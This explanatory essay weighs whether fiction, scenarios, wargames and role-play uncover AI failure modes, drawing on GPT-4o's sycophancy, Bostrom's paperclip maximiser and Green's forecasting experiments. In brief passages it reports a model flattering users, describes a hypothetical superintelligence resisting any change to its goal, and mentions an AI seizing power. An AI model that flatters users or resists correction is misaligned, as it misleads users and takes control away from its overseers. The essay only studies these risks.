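# Can speculative fiction and imaginative exercises reveal AI failure modes that analysis misses?

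## The question and the methods compared

People who want to anticipate how artificial intelligence (AI) might go wrong can use two broad kinds of method. *Imaginative methods* involve inventing concrete situations, in novels, films, written scenarios, wargames or design projects. *Analytic methods* involve theory, measurement or a systematic procedure, such as proving a theorem, running an experiment, examining a system part by part or extrapolating a trend. People use both to look for *failure modes*. A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or the people and institutions around it, can go wrong, described in enough detail to recognise when it happens. Admirers of science fiction often credit it with identifying failure modes that researchers overlooked, and military and civil planners make a similar case for scenarios and games. Whether they are right is largely a factual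 question, but the facts are hard to establish.

Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1941, features a robot that tells people what they want to hear. In late April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that behaved in much the same way. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A model that tells people what they want to hear rather than what is true is usually called *sycophantic*. The resemblance raises the question of whether Asimov foresaw this fault.

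The resemblance between "Liar!" and sycophancy in AI models does not by itself show that Asimov foresaw the problem. The robot would have to go wrong for a comparable reason, and Asimov would have to have described it before researchers did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the fault to a change in training. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For foresight to be useful, someone would also have to have acted on it, and here the record is discouraging. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but their launch process included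 no test for it and no rule for heeding testers. They released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Coming first, being right, making a difference

Saying that a story "predicted" something combines three claims. The first is *priority*, meaning that the work described a failure mode and its mechanism before any research publication did. Dates can settle this if the description is specific enough to date. The second is that the work got the mechanism right, which requires comparing the cause in the story with the cause that investigators later found. The third is that the work changed what people did, which can be shown only by testimony or documents that link the work to a decision.

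The film *WarGames* (1983) raised a question about computer security that the Pentagon then had to answer. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, which then treats nuclear war as a game to win. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. On June 8 he asked cabinet members and congressmen whether something like it could really happen, as MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan* also recounts. Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), reported back that the situation was much worse than the president thought. Latham then became the main author of NSDD-145, a presidential directive on computer security that Congress later overrode by law.

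So the film changed what people did, but some experts already knew of the danger. Kaplan (2016) explains that Latham answered as he did because he knew that the NSA had long been hacking Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and that others could some day do the same to the United States. He had learned of the danger early from a friend, the computer scientist Willis Ware, who was among the first to see it. The film was half right about the mechanism. Outsiders could get into sensitive computers, but Latham was thinking of foreign intelligence services. The directive also did not address the AI failure in the plot, a machine that cannot tell a simulated war from a real one.

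A story can lead to policy even when its mechanism is wrong. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) write in *The Rise of the Futurists* that Bill Clinton raised American spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack. They call the novel's premise biologically implausible.

### The imaginative methods

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the tools people use to think about what AI may become, from novels to opinion polls. Fiction is the most familiar of these. Novelists and screenwriters draw on what they have read and can invent. Avin values the freedom fiction allows and the fact that almost anyone can write it. He considers it unreliable for four reasons. Writers need to entertain their audience. They feel pressure to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. The few works that become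 popular reflect a narrow range of authors and viewpoints. Finally, buyers and critics seldom hold authors to account for misleading people about the future.

A *scenario* is a step-by-step account of one possible future, written to be plausible rather than to entertain. Government foresight units, think tanks and companies write them, usually several at a time, from trends, expert interviews and a list of the main uncertainties. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to the 1950s and to work on military planning, public policy and business strategy. For *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues consulted experts and then used morphological analysis, which involves listing the things that could vary and the values each could take, then looking for consistent combinations. They ended with five scenarios, including some in which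 AI capabilities level off. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, updates a set that officials first developed in 2023. The same office publishes *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual of twelve foresight tools.

In a *wargame*, officials, officers or subject experts play opposing roles and make decisions whose results shape the next move. The organisers supply an opening situation, rules and umpires. The game produces a record of the moves and a discussion of what surprised the players. Role-play and tabletop exercises are looser, and may involve little more than officials talking through a crisis. Montgomery and Nelson credit Dark Winter, a much-cited 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, with exposing a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Avin found hardly any realistic role-play about AI in his survey, and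 that gap led to the development of a game called Intelligence Rising.

*Speculative design* means making objects, images or stories from an imagined future so that people can react to them. Designers and academic researchers do most of it. They choose a technology that barely exists or does not exist yet, build or draw something from a world that has it, and record how people respond. One project that Barnett and colleagues reviewed concerned a microchip-based contraceptive implant. Governments also use the technique. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from Policy Horizons, the Canadian government's foresight unit, pairs four AI scenarios with "visual artifacts".

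A *wild card* is an event that planners judge unlikely but that would have a large effect. Planners brainstorm or search for odd signals to make a list of wild cards, so that someone considers them, and often work out the consequences of each. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) recommends the practice because projecting trends forward gives no warning of shocks. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023) adds that although any particular wild card is improbable, it is fairly common for one to occur. For example, if a planner lists a hundred unrelated events, each with a 1 per cent chance in a given year, the chance that at least one happens that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, but the planner can't tell from the list which it will be.

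Avin's verdicts take in the analytic tools as well, and he does not think any tool strictly better than the rest.

| Tool | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, fairly open participation | Weak realism, pull to extremes, no accountability |
| Study within one discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions, paralysing disagreements |
| Expert surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs; averaging offsets some biases | Poor predictions, frequent misunderstanding of questions |
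| Extrapolation of trends | Measurements that few people contest | Sudden breaks and feedback effects |
| Participatory workshops | Expert and public input, legitimacy for policy | High cost in time, money and tutoring |
| Role-play | Joint exploration by the people concerned | Heavy dependence on who is in the room |

### What counts as analysis

The comparison covers four kinds of analytic work. Theorists state assumptions about a class of systems and deduce how such systems must behave. Experimenters measure what an actual system does, as OpenAI did before its launch. Engineers carry out hazard analysis, going through a design component by component, or command by command, and asking at each step how it could fail and what would follow. Forecasters put probabilities on defined outcomes, and conscientious ones score their own accuracy afterwards. None of these methods is fully reliable,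 so imaginative methods ought to have a chance of outperforming them. Avin writes that specialists' predictions tend to fare poorly, for reasons that include bias, partial perspectives and nonlinear trends.

The two families of methods overlap. An engineer doing hazard analysis has to imagine how each step could fail, and experimenters sometimes build their trials around invented roles. In a RAND study, for instance, researchers played malign non-state actors planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes turning this mixture into a discipline by running behavioural experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. It recommends keeping to modest technologies, because nobody can realistically simulate a civilisation-changing AI in a laboratory.

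The best-known borderline case is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short philosophy paper, Bostrom (2003) asks what would happen if people built a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that such a system need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something as arbitrary as maximising the number of paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He supports this last claim with simple decision theory. An agent that wants X judges every option by how much X will result, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would usually mean less X. Bostrom then tells a story in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

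Bostrom's paperclip example could be classed as imagination or as analysis. One test is whether the argument survives without the story. Here it does, because the argument is about goals and what follows from having them, and any other trivial goal would serve as well as paperclips. By that test the paper is theory with an illustration. Yet the illustration is what people remember. In 2009 the philosopher Susan Schneider reprinted the paper in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, and the video game *Universal Paperclips* later let players play through the thought experiment. Any count of successes for imagination and analysis will depend on how this example is classed.

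### A failure of imagination

Governments' present interest in invented futures stems largely from the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter on lessons in the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and "failure of imagination" became the phrase that officials remembered. The Commission called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

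The chapter's evidence shows that several people had imagined this kind of attack beforehand, and that doing so changed very little. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as one scenario but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as distracting and too unrealistic. Clarke credited his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than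 to warnings from the intelligence agencies.

The Commission found that analysts had not done the work that should follow the idea. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a four-step method: thinking how a surprise attack might come, identifying telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collecting intelligence on those signs, and preparing defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied this method to aircraft. If it had, the Commission believed, analysts would soon have noticed that the plotters' hardest problem was finding a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign worth watching for, and people who read two reports from the summer of 2001 about possible extremists at flight schools in Arizona and Minnesota might have recognised their significance.

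This is persuasive, but it was put together after the event, with what the Commission called "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight". Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when there were tens of thousands and probably hundreds of thousands of threat warnings. Singling it out afterwards is *hindsight selection*, which means remembering the stories that came true and forgetting those that did not. Montgomery and Nelson describe how security planners nevertheless turned to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which means considering how bad an event would be and leaving its probability aside. They did so because earlier officials had in effect rounded small probabilities down to zero.

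### Discovery, communication or distraction

Those who see imagination as a means of discovery hold that analysts cannot test for, or put a probability on, a failure that nobody has thought of. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give the position a formal statement. They begin with a standard insurance model, in which total losses up to time *t* are the sum of the losses from each catastrophe so far:

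X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the size of one loss. To use the formula, an underwriter needs a distribution for Z, and therefore some idea of what could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort all possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group faster than waiting for disasters would.

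Their proposal is modelled on an American insurance exercise that comes close to the bureaucratised imagination the Commission wanted. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of caesium-137 from a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed narratives, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, in repeated rounds. The proof that this improves on using history alone assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that decision-makers have the full account of it in front of them. The scenarios that American agencies wrote and shelved before 2001 met neither condition.

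One view is that imagination mainly serves communication, because experts usually know the danger already and stories convey it to people who do not. *WarGames* fits this view well, with Ware as the expert and Reagan as the audience. Barnett and colleagues similarly describe scenario methods as turning complex information into something short and story-like from which lay people and experts can form an opinion. Their count of stated aims also supports this view. Of 59 computing papers that used scenarios or speculative design between 2015 and January 2025, 22 had the main aim of learning what stakeholders need and value, and 10 of anticipating threats. These figures describe what researchers were trying to do and don't show what they found.

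Some critics say that imagined cases distract people from likely dangers by drawing attention to vivid, improbable ones. Javorsky herself makes a similar complaint, recalling that when her institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. Montgomery and Nelson criticise the paperclip maximiser, which they call "extraordinarily implausible", for drawing attention away from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. In their retelling, the machine exterminates humanity in a war over resources. Bostrom's paper contains no such war, but it does describe a system that would resist with all its might any attempt to alter its goal, which is fairly close to the danger they would rather people discussed.

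## Arguments for and against learning from imagined cases

An imagined case can make someone notice a possibility, and it can also change how likely they think it is. Most arguments for imaginative methods are about noticing possibilities, while most arguments against them are about misjudging probabilities, so the two sides often don't address each other's claims. A few objections apply to both effects, and these matter most to anyone hoping to find new failure modes.

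### Opponents and other sources of surprise

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument for wargames in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. He argued that ordinary analysis cannot, even in principle, match the results of games, because a person, however rigorous or imaginative, is unable "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. Games also hold people's interest, help them memorise terrain and let officials try out policies they would not yet want to propose in earnest, but Schelling conceded that these benefits don't explain why analysis would fall short in principle.

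This is close to a tautology, since anything on the list has already occurred to its author. But it matters for method, because a planner working alone can examine only the moves they have thought of, while an opponent in a game chooses moves for their own reasons. Schelling wanted the teams to plan separately, neither knowing what the other knew, because bluff and misunderstanding arise only when each side has to interpret the other's conduct. He regarded the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 largely as a message to Khrushchev about Kennedy's intentions. The sender of such a message already knows what it means, and so will find it hard to judge how it will look to someone who does not.

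Schelling's remark applies to "heroic" imagination as well as to rigorous analysis, so a novelist working alone is in the same position as a solitary analyst. This is a reason to favour any method whose results its user does not control. Wargames are one such method and experiments are another, because a researcher who trains a model and measures its behaviour may get a result that nobody in the laboratory had thought of.

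A fixed procedure can help too. *Thomas Schelling* treats the remark as a defence of structured economic models, because even a basic model of supply and demand makes its user consider the possible reasons for a price change. Hazard analysis works in much the same way, because set questions, such as whether a part could act late or twice, turn up failures that people would not have thought of unprompted. So the theorem rules out less than it seems to, since a checklist may well lead someone to think of things that would never occur to them unaided.

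Games can also miss possibilities. If everyone in the room shares an assumption, nobody will make the move that exposes it, and the people who write the rules decide in advance which moves are allowed. At RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, mathematicians and social scientists disagreed in the 1950s about how to bring politics, economics, psychology and culture into military games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that each division built a political-military wargame based on its own approach.

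### What detail makes a writer decide

Advocates of fiction as a planning tool also argue that it forces writers to work out concrete details. A policy paper may say only that a hospital will use AI to prioritise patients. Someone writing a story set in that hospital has to decide who paid for the system, what the nurse sees on the screen, whether she may overrule it and what happens to a patient whom it ranks too low. Many failure modes depend on these details, which an abstract description can leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written year-by-year scenarios of AI progress, values the exercise for a similar reason. Concrete failures are also easier to check for than vague ones such as "loss of human oversight". Hospital managers could easily find out, for example, whether nurses have stopped reading alerts because most of them are false.

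Having to supply detail makes writers face these questions, but it doesn't help them answer correctly. They must choose an answer even when they don't know the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that an author can't say "I don't know," even though a character can. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), an iron crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent). An honest forecast would look rather like this, but nobody would want to read it as a story.

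### Imagination under constraint

Philosophers disagree about whether imagination can ever answer questions as well as raise them. People seem to learn from it every day, as when they picture a sofa going through a doorway and conclude that it will fit. They also use it to escape from reality. In the 2016 collection *Knowledge Through Imagination*, the editors Amy Kind and Peter Kung find it puzzling that one capacity serves both purposes. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* disagrees, since people also use their eyes both to learn about their surroundings and to enjoy paintings.

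In *Imagining Under Constraints*, Kind (2016) argues that imagining can justify beliefs about the world if the imaginer constrains it by the facts. Under the reality constraint, the imagined scene must start from things as they are, so an imagined sofa must have the real sofa's dimensions. Under the change constraint, the scene must then develop as the world would, so the sofa can't bend. In an abstract published by Glasgow's Centre for the Study of Perceptual Experience, Kind gives the inventor Nikola Tesla as an example of someone whose imaginings justified his ideas as well as generating them. Tesla wrote that he built and ran his devices in his head, and that the real ones always worked as he had conceived them.

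Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, doubt both the Tesla example and Kind's theory. In the same autobiography, Tesla admits that many of his early ideas were delusions because he knew too little about the principles involved. They argue that if an imaginer deliberately applies known principles to known facts, those principles justify the conclusion, and the process is ordinary hypothetical reasoning. Doing it in the head gives the conclusion no more support than doing it on a blackboard. If the imaginer cannot say what principles are at work, the only reason to trust the result is a good track record, and people's record is uneven even for simple physics. In a classic experiment, many people predicted that an object shot from a curved tube would keep curving, when it actually travels straight.

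Kinberg and Levy seem to have the stronger argument, and their dilemma applies to stories about AI. People who picture a sofa in a doorway can draw on their experience of handling furniture, but people who picture a machine unlike any yet built have no such experience and must borrow their principles from elsewhere. Bostrom borrowed from decision theory when he argued that a paperclip maximiser would resist any change to its goal. Other writers borrow from what they know of companies, armies or bureaucracies. When such an imagined case deserves belief, the justification comes from the borrowed principles. A scenario set next year, about systems already in use, can meet both constraints much better than a novel set in the next century.

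The philosopher Gregory Currie is sceptical about fiction in particular. In *Book Symposium*, an introduction to his own book on the subject, he writes that fiction's capacity to provide learning "is often exaggerated". According to Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie complains of a double standard in which people who say that fiction misleads or corrupts its readers rightly face demands for evidence, while people who say that it educates them face less scrutiny. Attempts to test such claims empirically are recent, according to *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024).

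Currie also thinks that what readers take from fiction is unreliable because nobody has tested it through peer review, experiment or argument. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie underrates imagination in science, which aims at bold discoveries that often overturn what had seemed secure. Boyd is right about where scientific ideas come from, but scientists then test those ideas, and Currie's complaint is that nobody tests what readers take from fiction. The comparison with science therefore supports stories as a source of conjectures much more than as a source of knowledge.

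### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky's essay is about people who apply ideas from fiction to the real world without testing them. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" to a talk he gave in 2003, and defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a story. Yudkowsky's standard example is a person who hears "Suppose we build a very smart AI" and asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Such people don't believe the film, but they treat it as a historical precedent, as if it had happened on a planet much like Earth. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this too. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would add little to intelligence, he objected that the character had lost most of his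 hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a man who had never existed.

He also objects to the way stories introduce hypotheses. He measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking out one future from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits. The first 98 bits leave four candidates, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach a short list. Anyone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has put one candidate on the short list without any of that evidence. The question also suggests a long struggle between two armies, which leads people to ask who will win instead of how many different kinds of mind engineers could build.

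One objection to learning from fiction is what Bostrom (2002) calls *good-story bias*. He argues in *Existential Risks* that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the probability of those that make good stories. His example of a neglected future is sudden human extinction, with no warning and no successor civilisation. It may be much more probable than a war in which heroes repel an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

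Storytelling tends to filter out other things besides extinction. Most stories need a conflict in which both sides can fight back, which leaves out accidents where nobody opposes anybody. A story also needs a protagonist who notices what is wrong and can act on it, so harm that leaves millions of people slightly worse off without their knowing makes poor material. Villains with motives are easier to write than badly chosen measures of success, yet the trouble with GPT-4o came partly from a signal based on users' clicks and required no ill will. Finally, a story has to end. Doctors who gradually lose their skills because they rely on a diagnostic system provide no climax, and neither does a fault that keeps coming back after engineers patch it.

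A classification of risks can include undramatic failures because it doesn't have to keep an audience in suspense. Bostrom's paper sorts *existential risks*, those that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential, into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, and a whimper is the gradual but irrevocable disappearance of the things people value. A screenwriter would find it far easier to sell a film about a bang than one about a whimper. Scenarios and wargames escape some of the pressures on fiction because they don't need a hero, but a game's designer has to give the players decisions to make, so games will seldom include a failure that leaves nobody anything to decide.

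As a remedy, Bostrom suggests raising one's credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones, which might leave the total estimate of existential risk higher than before. His suggestion is conditional, and he describes the evidence on biases in estimating risk as ambiguous. The correction is for intuitions that films have shaped, so it doesn't justify dismissing a danger merely because it resembles a film. An estimate based on measurement or a sound argument needs no discount for that resemblance.

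### The arithmetic of a detailed story

Each added detail lowers the probability of a story, even though psychologists have found that detail can make one seem more likely. Take a story with ten steps, each of which has probability 0.8 given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(story) = 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

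Each step looks like a reasonable bet, yet the whole story will be wrong about eight times in nine. A ten-step story would need steps with a probability of about 0.93 each to have an even chance of coming true. Yudkowsky adds that people give all these "burdensome details" a short label, which makes a long string of assumptions look like a single idea.

A philosopher's scenario also becomes less probable with each uncertain step, even without characters or dialogue. In an appendix, Bostrom uses a chain of eleven links to explain how evolution might lead to a whimper, and describes it as "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". If each link had probability 0.8 given the ones before, the whole chain would have probability 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09.

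But 0.11 is the probability of one exact sequence, and a safety engineer cares about the probability of the failure within it. Suppose the failure has happened by the third step, and the other seven steps cover who discovers it, how the newspapers react and whether the company survives. The first three steps have a joint probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51. Other sequences might lead to the same failure, which would make it more probable still. The full story's probability is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the failure. Forecasters would do better to cut a scenario back to the steps that the failure requires before estimating its probability.

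### Finding a possibility and judging it

A story can be useful even if it is a poor forecast. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they find out whether the ideas are true. Spaulding's *Imagination Through Knowledge* places imagination wholly in the context of discovery. In her example, someone sees John making fun of Mary and wonders why. John may dislike her, like her and want her attention, or just be amusing himself. Imagination produces these possible explanations, but other mental capacities have to evaluate them before anyone can claim to know John's motive.

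Wei Dai applied the same distinction to science fiction in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky. He accepts that fiction can't provide much evidence, but argues that it can provide insight. A main form of insight is a hypothesis that one had not considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis, but for anyone else such insight can matter a great deal. Under Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, and leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect. Suppose instead that a story persuades an engineer to give some fault a probability of 1 per cent. If test results are then 50 times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability rises to about 34 per cent.

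One commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world people would get such hypotheses from serious analysis of what could happen, and that this is the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser. Another agreed that this would be ideal, but thought that most readers would never have encountered certain futuristic ideas if they had had to wait for serious studies. Dated cases are needed to check whether fiction really introduced the ideas first. The theoretical disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Yudkowsky also believes that finding the right hypothesis is most of the work, though he doubts that stories do it. Whether they do depends on how the author arrived at the idea. An idea reasoned from a mechanism merits attention because the author has already narrowed down the possibilities somewhat, while one chosen because it would look good on screen merits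 little more than an idea picked at random.

Several objections no longer apply if people use stories only to find possibilities. If nobody is asked to believe a ten-step story, it doesn't matter that it is improbable or that its author had to invent the hero's weapon. Currie's complaint about the lack of testing also stops applying once somebody tests the idea. But these objections all apply again when an agency treats a scenario as a forecast, and it is easy to slip from one use to the other. Even Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, found himself defending the abilities of a fictional character.

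Kinberg and Levy also allow imagined possibilities a modest role in justification. A claim that nothing can go wrong with a system is only as strong as the search for ways something could. An imagined failure can test such a claim even if it is unlikely. An engineer who says a failure is impossible must answer any coherent account of how it could happen, even if the account comes from fiction.

One remaining objection is that hypotheses take time to check. A method that produces a thousand of them, with one real danger among them, may be worse than useless to an office that can examine ten. Richard Clarke made a similar point about suicide hijacking, which he said would have been one speculative theory among many. A related problem is that imagined cases can crowd out other ideas. Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging thing about borrowing other people's imaginations is that it stops people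 from using their own. Grba (2025) similarly argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction can make certain ideas about AI standard, whether or not they are valid, and displace alternatives. Separating discovery from probability doesn't answer these last two claims, because they concern which possibilities people consider at all.

Good-story bias persists for the same reason. Readers can lower their estimate of the chance of a robot war once they remember that it makes a good film, but they can't raise their estimate for a failure that appears in no story and that they haven't thought of themselves. Commissioning more stories may not help, because writers who all need conflict, a hero and an ending tend to leave out the same things. Schelling's theorem then applies to fiction as a whole much as it does to one person. The missing failures are more likely to be found by people working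 under different pressures, such as an engineer with a checklist or an experimenter with an unexpected result.

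## Experiments on whether imagining helps people foresee

Schelling argued that a game can show planners moves they would never have thought of, but he offered no data. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to his claim, and others on the worry that imagining an event makes it seem more likely than it is.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) introduces its experiments with a story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator that wanted to know how the market would behave after the government split up the state's remaining generating business in 1999. Its executives played the generating companies' managers in a series of trading simulations, but they ignored the results, which clashed badly with their own beliefs about the market. The company's general manager for electricity trading later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold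 the future, as we were to find out to our cost". Such a story is weak evidence because people tend to pick out successful forecasts in hindsight, and Green set out to collect better evidence.

### Acting out a conflict

Green used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each he had a neutral description and a list of possible final decisions, including the real one. Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others acted the dispute out. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whose help they had to accept if they had not agreed after 30 minutes of bargaining. The decision each group reached counted as its forecast. Green also emailed the material to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose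 results depend on what other parties choose.

Role-players got 64 per cent of their 158 forecasts right, averaged across the six disputes. The game theorists got 37 per cent of 99 right, and people using unaided judgement got 28 per cent of 207. Picking from the lists at random would have scored 27 per cent.

Critics suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, and left out the one earlier case in which the parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

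| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
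| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. Pooling the role-playing groups' decisions gave the right answer for seven of the eight. Most people expect the opposite. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators to guess how accurate each method would be, and the median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play by novices.

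It is less clear that game theory itself performed worse. For the first study, Green wrote to 558 people and got usable forecasts from 21. He then had five economics students read the theorists' accounts of how they had reached their forecasts and rate how far each had applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2 out of 10, so many of the experts may have been guessing like everyone else. Armstrong argues in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the biases in the design favoured the game theorists. But he had collected much of the role-play data himself, so a view from someone less involved would be useful.

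A step-by-step forecasting method provides a better test of analysis. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, includes a method called structured analogies, in which people list similar past conflicts and rate how similar each was. The outcomes of the closest cases then determine the forecast. People using this method were right 45 per cent of the time, well above unaided judgement but well below the 62 per cent for acted interaction.

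### Thinking about the other side

Negotiators and military planners are often advised to imagine themselves in the other party's position. This takes far less effort than having people act out a conflict, and Green and Armstrong, in *Role Thinking* (2011), tested whether it predicts decisions as well. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates studying organisational behaviour to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. Across nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

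So picturing the other side's point of view added almost nothing, while acting it out roughly doubled accuracy. Green's thesis offers evidence that this gain did not come just from role-players working in groups, since collaboration did not seem to make forecasters who stayed outside the conflict any more accurate. Expertise does not account for the gap either. The role-players were mostly students, and in Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, 106 forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices.

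One explanation, which fits Schelling's argument, is that role-players have to respond to moves they did not choose. Having a role also changes how people read the facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which participants read identical papers about a legal dispute. Those who expected to act for the complainant came to a different view of a fair settlement from those who expected to act for the defendant. This bias is useful in a simulation because the real parties have it too.

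One of Green's cases fits this account less well. In the dispute that he dropped from the later study, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product. The players were all directors, and nobody played an opponent such as the consumers or the regulator. They still got the answer right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for unaided judgement and 84 per cent for game theorists. Taking on a director's duties and meeting with other directors may have been enough to improve their accuracy.

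Either way, the results cast doubt on the idea that a lone author can foresee how a conflict will go by imagining it carefully. A novelist writing both sides of a negotiation is doing something closer to role thinking than to role-play. Novelists work on a plot for months, much longer than the minutes Green's volunteers spent, but the extra time may not help. Game theorists who took longer over a forecast were no more accurate than those who hurried.

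### Explaining a failure that has not happened

Role-play is used to predict what people will do, while the *premortem* is meant to find flaws in a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein describes the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007). The leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member then writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness. The team shares the reasons one at a time and revises the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing during planning for a piece of military software pointed out in the premortem that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers knew of a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

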